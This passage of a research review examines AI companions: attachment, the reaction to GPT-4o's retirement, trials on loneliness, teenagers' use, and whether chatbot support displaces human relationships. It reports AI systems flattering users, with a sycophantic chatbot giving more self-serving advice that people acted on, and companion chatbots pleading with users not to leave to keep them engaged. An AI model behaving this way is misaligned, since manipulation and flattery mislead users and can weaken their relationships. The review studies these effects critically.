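Sadness is also an indirect measure of wanting. The most natural measure would be how often people came back, but the study paid participants to attend scheduled sessions, so attendance is weak evidence of wanting. Researchers could test wanting more directly by leaving the chatbot available after the payments stop and counting who returns. The increase in people's stated interest in AI companionship suggests that some would. A single session with a friendly version had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

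### Well-being and beliefs about AI

The friendly versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more per conversation than the cold ones, but the improvement shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on longer-term emotional health, a combination of well-being, depression and anxiety scores. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so even a modest effect is unlikely. They also had no clear effect on social health, which covered loneliness and social connections.

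In the trial, a friendly chatbot was no better for people than a cold one. This doesn't show that chatbots have no effect, because everyone in the trial used one. People who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had a single session, but the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could spend on something more useful, rather than harming them directly.

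The clearest lasting changes were in how people thought about AI. Participants saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but those with friendly versions placed it 14 points closer to a friend. They also rated AI systems 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious or having feelings.

The trial has other limits. The model was much smaller than the best of its time, conversations lasted only five to ten minutes, and participants didn't choose their chatbot. Someone who picks a companion character and talks to it for hours might become far more attached, or might have been lonelier to begin with. The results therefore apply better to ordinary people than to devoted users.

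### The comparison with human relationships

The split between liking and wanting may just reflect how relationships mature. The excitement of a new friendship or marriage also fades as the attachment deepens, and people don't usually call that an addiction. Kirk and colleagues accept this but argue that a healthy relationship also brings growing benefits. In their trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, and their well-being didn't improve.

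This answer is somewhat persuasive, because two people who talk every weekday for a month usually learn a lot about each other, and we would expect each to feel better understood. But the trial had no group that talked to a human partner. Short, scheduled conversations with a human stranger, on topics from a menu, might also become less satisfying after four weeks. A new human friend might not noticeably change someone's depression or loneliness scores in a month either.

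People also still felt more understood by the friendly chatbots than by the cold ones, so they got more from them than a craving. Enjoyment and attachment separated slightly in the trial, in a direction that would be worrying if it continued. The trial can't show whether the separation grows over years or whether it happens only with machines.

### When Replika and GPT-4o changed

People often discover how attached they are to something when it disappears. In 2023, the companion app Replika stopped letting users have erotic conversations with their characters. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes earlier research in which users experienced the change as equivalent to their companion's death.

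OpenAI set off a similar reaction in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update to GPT-4o in April. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

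Some of the protests read like grief. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. But many people had practical complaints. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days and found that 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13% said the user relied on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user who ran a creative business called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow".

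These are percentages of posts rather than users, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. People who join a campaign to save a model are likely to be unusually attached to it, and they have a reason to write dramatically. Wu later collected 61,846 posts written up to March 2026 and found that users also objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions and doubted that the replacements were adequate.

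The sudden loss of choice may itself have made people want GPT-4o more. Lai cites research on reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom, and argues that the forced switch helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The evidence is that posts with words about lost choice were more likely to contain words about users' rights. Both kinds of words express the same complaint, so the association can't establish that the loss of choice caused the protest.

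Emotional use of ChatGPT seems to have been growing before the switch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that among Reddit posts about ChatGPT's benefits, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o's release to 41% afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at about 23%. GPT-4o's manner may have encouraged this, but people were also discovering new uses for chatbots at the time.

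De Freitas summarises a study with three colleagues that compared Reddit posts from before and after the Replika and GPT-5 changes. Both changes provoked anger and sadness, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often said they had lost their companion's personality completely. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version. The loss may have distressed them, but people who were already struggling may also have been more attached.

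The same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, other technologies or a pet. Of the losses they considered, users expected to mourn only a pet more than their companion. They also felt closer to the companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. So the most intense GPT-4o posts are a poor guide to how ordinary ChatGPT users feel.

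Users sometimes miss a chatbot's personality rather than the product itself. Banks found in an earlier study that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others saw it as inseparable from the app and grieved a permanent death. #Keep4o users still had ChatGPT, but many felt that the personality had gone and called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint clinically and did not find that the newer models had lost their empathy. Users may have been reacting to some other change in style, or to the loss of a style they were used to.

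These reactions are good evidence of attachment but not of a split between liking and wanting, because the people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted it back and also said how much they had enjoyed it.

### Why companions may be unusually easy to get attached to

De Freitas argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment" objects, which provoke especially strong attachment because they combine features that other objects of attachment have only in part. Celebrities don't respond to each fan, pets respond but can't put someone's feelings into words, and friends can do both but may be asleep or disapproving. An AI companion responds, seems to empathise, validates the user, rarely judges and is always available.

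The argument is plausible, and Replika users' expectation that they would mourn their chatbot supports it. But listing features doesn't show that each one strengthens attachment, or that more of them always strengthens it further. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the most relationship-seeking version produced less attachment than the moderate one. The list also includes seeming sentient, yet the most bonded users in the survey by Sahandi and Banks were on average unsure whether their AI could feel anything. Of the four signs of attachment, De Freitas considers the evidence for a secure base the most tentative.

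The more original part of the account concerns caregiving. People want comfort when they are upset, but they also want to comfort others who seem upset. Unlike a celebrity or a favourite mug, a character that pleads with the user not to leave can appeal to this second motive, so leaving can feel like abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a source of comfort.

The farewell experiments with companion chatbots give this idea only limited support, because pleas kept people in the conversation for much less time than appeals to their curiosity. However, the participants had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that pleas will keep people longer once those people are attached to the chatbot. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a warm or an impersonal chatbot for several weeks, then comparing how they respond when it asks them to stay.

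## Companion apps, loneliness and well-being

Many people who write about companion apps say the apps make them less lonely. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that 19.5% of reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, and the others averaged 4.0. But people who tried Replika and stayed lonely may have deleted it without writing a review, so ratings can't show whether the app reduces loneliness.

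Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. Someone can feel lonely in a shared flat, and someone who lives alone may not. Studies of chatbots measure at least three different outcomes:

- momentary loneliness, which is how lonely someone feels right now, for example just after a chat
- lasting loneliness, which is how lonely someone has generally felt over weeks or months
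- general well-being, which includes mood and satisfaction with life

A pleasant chat can relieve loneliness for an hour without reducing it over a month. In research described in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, chatbots with high emotional intelligence raised users' psychological well-being but lowered their social well-being.

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence in favour of companions concerns momentary loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues gave people one of five things to do for 15 minutes and asked how lonely they felt before and after. The companion was a friendly chatbot called Jessie, which ran on a version of GPT-3. The human stranger was another participant. The table shows average loneliness on a 100-point scale:

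| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chat with the companion posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chat with a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watch YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Do nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, but the groups were small. The reported statistics imply that the true difference between the two could be nearly 7 points in either direction, which is as large as the effect. The companion also did not clearly reduce loneliness more than YouTube did. The fall was statistically significant after the companion chat and not quite significant after YouTube, but the 3.7-point gap between them could easily be chance.

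The companion posing as a human had the largest effect, but the researchers included only the 37% of that group who were fooled. A good conversation may be part of what convinces people that their partner is human, so the result doesn't show that believing this helps.

A later experiment in the same paper is more convincing, because it had 1,381 participants and compared three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with the companion and by 2.1 points after one with a plain assistant. It didn't change significantly after a chat with a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The difference between the companion and the plain assistant had an effect size between small and medium (Cohen's d = 0.38).

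De Freitas and colleagues think the companion worked mainly because it made people feel heard, meaning that it seemed to listen with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. These ratings explained more of the companion's advantage than ratings of each chatbot's competence did. But people rated the chatbot after the conversation, so some may have called it a good listener because they already felt better.

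The plain assistant was also colder than an ordinary chatbot. It had instructions to be formal and avoid personal interaction, and each message carried a label saying it was AI-generated. ChatGPT with its usual manner might therefore relieve loneliness more.

A companion can signal approval through attention and respect without flattering the user. The experiment didn't separate the companion's attention from its agreement, so it can't show whether a companion has to be sycophantic to relieve loneliness.

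Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because they answered questions about loneliness both before and after the chat. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which 713 people answered the questions only after the chat. Average loneliness was 25.6 after a chat with the companion and 36.9 after one with the limited bot, so the earlier questions can't explain the effect.

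### Whether the relief lasts

In a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average chat. It also fell gradually over the week in both groups, but no faster among those who chatted. The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), accordingly describes "momentary reductions" in loneliness.

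Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and four colleagues tested whether two weeks of daily chats would reduce lasting loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities:

- texting a randomly chosen fellow student
- texting Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in
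- writing one sentence in a journal

The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and again on day 15. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The students who texted Sam felt less negative after their chats than the journal writers did, but they were no less lonely than the journal writers two weeks later.

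Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students did express much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't vary how much support students could give.

A fellow student also offers things that no chatbot can, such as an invitation to a study group. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. The chance of making a friend could explain why a human did better than a chatbot here but not in the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The stranger in that experiment was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would probably never meet again.

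The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely initially, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions might be more useful to isolated people, such as some older adults. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she compares chatbots to a snack that is worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food.

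De Freitas's review describes a longer trial with more favourable results. In this six-week study of college students, a wellness-focused companion reduced loneliness, improved well-being and made students feel more connected to their university, compared with no app. But a comparison with no app can't separate the effect of companionship from that of wellness advice or of having something new to do each day. Li's experiment partly addresses the last problem by comparing a chatbot with a journal, and the chatbot had no advantage.

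### Four weeks with ChatGPT

News stories often cite a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how people used the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and what they discussed (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

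In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, when the analysis held daily use constant. This comparison is risky because the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can create misleading differences. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

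The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, which is the result that made the headlines. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but it couldn't adjust for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship was falling apart might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and end up lonelier.

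The random assignment offers a better clue about the effect of using a chatbot more. People assigned the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for text users, but the revised analysis found no significant difference in loneliness. A couple of extra minutes a day therefore probably does little harm, unless the voice had a benefit that offset it. The heaviest user in the trial averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to people who spend hours with a companion.

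The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also found that making a chatbot friendlier had no clear effect on loneliness. A chatbot's style therefore seems to make little difference to lasting loneliness, but neither trial can show whether using a chatbot at all affects it.

### People who choose companions

Researchers assigned chatbots to the participants in these trials. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, instead studied people who had chosen a companion app themselves. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

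Only 12% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner. So many people who came for entertainment had formed some kind of relationship with their chatbot.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70) than other users with the same intensity of use. The gap was a little over a third of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues also found lower well-being when they identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots or from the donated chats.

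They report that the gap was wider among intensive users and among those who were more willing to share personal matters with chatbots. These two patterns are quite different, as the estimates in the paper make clear:

| Difference in well-being for each standard deviation more of | People seeking companionship | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | about 0 | +0.30 |
| Willingness to share personal matters | −0.30 | +0.08 |

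Companionship seekers who used chatbots intensively reported no lower well-being than those who used them less. Among other users, intensive use was associated with higher well-being, which widened the gap between them and companionship seekers. The measure of intensity may partly explain this, because it included pride in using chatbots as well as time spent, so people who enjoyed them scored higher. Sharing personal matters, however, was associated with lower well-being among companionship seekers. Only about 130 people gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship seekers from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead.

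In a Stanford study of AI companions, people with fewer close friends and relatives sought companionship more often and had lower well-being in general. However, companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent whether people had small or large social networks. The study therefore gives no sign that companions are especially harmful to people with few friends, or that they make up for having few friends. News coverage has nonetheless emphasised this group. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with small social networks who turn to companions for emotional support.

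Intensive use in general had a stronger positive link with well-being among people with small networks. Each standard deviation increase in intensity was associated with 0.36 points more well-being for people whose networks were one standard deviation below average, compared with 0.14 points for those one standard deviation above. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but a single survey can't show whether this or another interpretation is right.

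### Why the survey can't show cause

In Stanford's article, Diyi Yang, who leads the lab behind the study, says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't support this claim because it measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 60 of the lonely people and 60 of the other 800 start using a companion app. Half of the users are lonely, compared with 140 of the 880 non-users (16%). A survey would show that users are about three times as likely to be lonely, even if the app had no effect. If the app cured ten of its lonely users, 42% of users would still be lonely and the app would still look harmful.

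The link between sharing personal matters and lower well-being is especially open to this problem. Of the donated conversations in which people revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more painful things to share and lower well-being, whether or not a chatbot is making them worse. The well-being score also included questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, so it partly measured the reasons people look for companionship.

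Surveying the same people repeatedly deals with some of this. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. There were 2,149 participants, of whom 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

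People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be causing both.

The result also depended on the measure. Folk and Dunn assessed emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn thinks the broader measure captures something more stable, which chatbot use would be slow to change. The isolation result may also have been a fluke, since the analysis was exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads people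 to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first pattern appeared on both measures.

Following people over time shows which change came first. The researchers also accounted for major events such as moving house or a breakup, but they couldn't account for everything. A person who is slowly becoming depressed might start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, even if the chatbot had no effect.

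Random assignment solves this problem, but the trials so far have mostly given companions to people who hadn't gone looking for one. Dunn says nobody knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Researchers could find out by recruiting lonely people who are about to install a companion app and randomly assigning half of them to wait three months. They could also ask a randomly chosen group of existing users to take a break, though the results would include the distress of losing a companion as well as the effect of living without one.

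Sudden changes to an app, such as Replika's removal of erotic conversations, resemble an experiment because users don't choose when they happen. They show that losing a companion can hurt, but not that the companion had been good for the user, since people also suffer when they give up things that harm them.

### Adolescents

In April and May 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative US sample of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. According to De Freitas's summary, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

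About a third of the teenagers used companions for any kind of social interaction, including friendship, romance, role-play, emotional support and practising conversations, so these figures don't mean that most teenagers have an AI friend. Only 12% used them for emotional or mental health support, and 18% to practise social interactions. Still, a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, and 31% found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking with friends. The survey is more than a year and a half old and companions have improved since, so current figures may be higher.

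The effect of this use on teenagers is much less clear. The loneliness studies described above recruited adults or university students, so they haven't tested whether a chat relieves a 14-year-old's loneliness, whether months of use reduce or increase it, or whether a companion affects how teenagers learn to make friends. Folk and Dunn's year of data covers only adults, and Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, even though Character.AI's fictional characters obviously appeal to younger users.

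Teenagers may respond differently from adults. De Freitas argues that they may find it harder to leave a companion that seems to need them, because their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control. In the meme experiment by da Silva Pinho and colleagues, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood about twice as much as adults', so teenagers might also react more strongly when a companion's affection changes. But most teenagers see people their own age at school every day, so they have more chances to make friends than many lonely adults do.

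Researchers could repeat Li's experiment with pupils starting at a new school, after getting parents' consent and planning how to respond to signs of distress. Following the pupils for a school year would show whether those who texted a classmate kept the friendship, and whether those who texted a chatbot made fewer friends or just made them later.

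## Whether AI support displaces support from people

Displacement is the replacement of contact with people, or reliance on them, by use of a technology. It can take at least three forms:

- people spend less time with others
- people become less inclined to confide in others or ask them for help
- people find the time they do spend with others less satisfying

These forms of displacement don't have to occur together, so evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Someone might see friends every weekend but tell only a chatbot about a failing marriage. Someone else might stop asking colleagues for help with spreadsheets and use the time saved to have dinner with their family.

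### Whom people would rather confide in

A month of personal conversations with ChatGPT seems to change whom people would choose to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report further results from the 28-day trial of 981 people that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues:

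| Assigned topic | Preference for people | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything they liked | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the contrast suggests that the personal conversations caused the shift. However, Shi and colleagues report the change within each group but no test of the difference between groups.

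One interpretation of the shift towards AI support is path dependence, in which an early choice makes similar choices more likely later. For example, someone asks a chatbot to help with a tense email, mentions being angry with a colleague, and gets a kind reply. The next time they are angry, they go straight to the chatbot. If this is common, AI could start to displace support from people through ordinary office work as well as through companion apps.

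The trial shows that people's stated preferences changed, but it doesn't show whom they turned to when they were upset. Someone who finds ChatGPT a better listener than expected has good reason to rate it more highly, but may still confide in friends as much as before.

### Five studies of agreeable advice

Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether a sycophantic chatbot has a stronger effect of this kind than a neutral one, in five studies with a total of 3,075 participants. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, while the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking a side. Both ran on GPT-4o.

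In Study 1, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want four kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In Study 2, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and rated the support it gave. The table shows the differences as Cohen's d:

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from the sycophantic chatbot than from the neutral one |
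|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and practical advice | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

The sycophantic chatbot was therefore better than the neutral one at providing the kind of support people mostly want from friends and family. Study 2 had no human partners, so it can't show whether the chatbot provided as much of this support as a friend would.

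Study 3 tested what people expect from a confidant after talking to a chatbot. The 592 participants each named a confidant, discussed their problem with one of the chatbots, and then imagined discussing it with the confidant. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the confidant understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). This second effect is the more direct sign of displacement, because it removes a reason to call the confidant. But Study 3 measured only expectations, and some people may still have talked to their confidant.

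In Study 4, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 participants to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so agreement might matter less in a typical conversation.

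People usually prefer to ask friends and family for advice rather than AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-world social contact, by 0.19 points (d = 0.20).

Study 4 found signs that people were less inclined to confide and less satisfied, but no significant difference in time spent with others (d = −0.03), in how well understood people felt by others (d = −0.08), or in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong (d = 0.01). Self-ratings didn't reliably change either. The result on time doesn't rule out a reduction, because with about 340 people in each group, the study could easily have missed one of 0.15 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the effects it did find.

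These comparisons with the neutral chatbot measure the effect of the chatbot's agreement, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all, because both groups used one.

In Study 5, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Because a small majority preferred the sycophantic chatbot, any effect of agreeable chatbots on relationships may reach many people.

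### Why satisfaction might fall

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people compare the support they get from friends with the support they get from AI. Someone who gets used to a chatbot that seems to understand at once may start to hold friends to that standard, and so find a friend who needs ten minutes of explanation less understanding than before.

In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. People with a narrower gap also tended to be less satisfied with their social contact. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, combines these two links into an indirect effect of −0.079 points (95% confidence interval −0.135 to −0.029), or 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

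The remaining 59% of the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't show it is zero, because the study may have been too small to detect it.

The 41% is also questionable because the gap is the difference between two ratings, and one of them, how well people feel understood by others, is already close to a measure of social satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction depended only on people's friends, and nobody compared friends with chatbots. People with unsympathetic friends would have narrow gaps and low satisfaction, so the gap would still predict satisfaction. The sycophantic chatbot would also narrow the gap by raising the other rating. Combining these two links, the analysis would produce an indirect effect even though nobody had made the comparison.

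Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood by the AI did not by itself explain the fall in satisfaction. Their theory predicts this result, but we would also see it if only the ratings of friends mattered. A better test would use a chatbot that shows just as much understanding but doesn't take the user's side, or randomly prompt some people to compare their chatbot with their friends.

The advice itself could also have lowered satisfaction. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people were more inclined to act on it. For example, someone who follows advice not to help a friend move house may find the friend less pleasant to be around afterwards.

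In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested another possibility, that people came away from the chatbot thinking worse of those they had quarrelled with. Compared with the neutral chatbot, one conversation with the sycophantic one did not increase blame towards the other person or make people worse at seeing the other side.

This result suggests that criticism may have caused some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, since their experiments had no neutral group. But the studies measured different outcomes, and people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

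### Three weeks with Replika

A trial with a group that used no chatbot offers some evidence against displacement. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

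After a week, the Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, the opposite of what we would expect if a companion satisfied people's need for company. They averaged 1.95 on a 5-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The difference was about the same after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the third.

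This could mean that chatting with Replika gives people an appetite for human company, or that it leaves them feeling needier. The scale doesn't distinguish between the two or record whether anyone saw a friend. The trial was also too small to detect effects the size of those in Study 4 by Ibrahim and colleagues. With about 77 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only effects of around 0.45 standard deviations or larger.

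### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT.

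The table compares how much the two groups changed from the start of the study, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interaction | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | 0.007 |
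| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The reduction in loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the people who gave up AI would be less lonely than the average person in the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Emotional state and general well-being did not significantly improve.

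According to the abstract, giving up AI increased the time people spent socialising. Averaged over the two weeks, the increase was not statistically significant, but the difference between the groups grew significantly from day to day.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared two chatbots, whereas this experiment compared having AI with not having it, so it is better evidence on whether AI use reduces contact with people. But it provides little evidence about synthetic social approval, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment also can't separate the effect of losing ChatGPT's compliments from the effect of losing its practical help, such as recipes and summaries.

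People's own accounts suggest several reasons for the change. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of those who gave up AI said they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 9.2% mentioned less time on their devices or fewer distractions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from less screen time, and giving up another absorbing app might have helped as much. About 42% reported little or no change.

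The two groups were also paid differently, with people receiving $80 for staying off AI for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. The extra $74 might have paid for a few meals out with friends, although it didn't noticeably improve participants' emotional state. The higher pay may also have made people more likely to report the benefits they thought the researchers expected. OpenAI helped fund the payments but had no role in the design or analysis.

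More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). If sociable people were more likely to leave the one-day group, that group would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for dropouts, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they measured. About 19% of those who finished the two weeks had cheated by using AI at some point, which probably made the differences between the groups smaller.

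Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. They reported using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use. The people who gave up AI for longer may have kept up some of the contacts they had made. But only 442 of the original 625 people answered this survey, so the lasting effect is less certain than the one during the experiment.

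### A year with Character.AI

People who use chatbots for companionship may lose more human contact than other users, because they seek conversation rather than information. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It follows up the Stanford survey that linked using chatbots for companionship with lower well-being.

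People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of extra intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time, and each standard deviation of time with people went with 0.14 more well-being. The product of these two numbers is the indirect link between intensity and well-being through time with people:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

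The direct link, the part not explained by time spent with people, was −0.06 and not statistically significant. Results were similar for companionship and willingness to share personal matters.

Lower in-person interaction accounts for about 30% of the total link between chatbot use and well-being, so the estimates don't support the abstract's statement that the links are "mainly explained" by it. The direct link is more than twice as large as the indirect one, though less precisely estimated. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the direct link between intensity of use and well-being was −0.11 and statistically significant, which leaves only about a sixth of the total for time with people.

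The survey also can't show that chatbots reduced anyone's time with people. Zhang and colleagues asked how much time participants spent with people only at the follow-up, in a single question about the past week. Someone who had always spent most evenings alone would look the same in the data as someone who had stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot. A breakup or an illness during the year could also have reduced a person's social life and well-being while leading them to use a chatbot more.

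Chatbot use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end, once the analysis accounted for earlier well-being and current use. The association between use and well-being was also weaker in simulations that gave more weight to earlier use. These results are what we would expect if a person's current circumstances affect both their chatbot use and their well-being, but they don't rule out harm from continued use.

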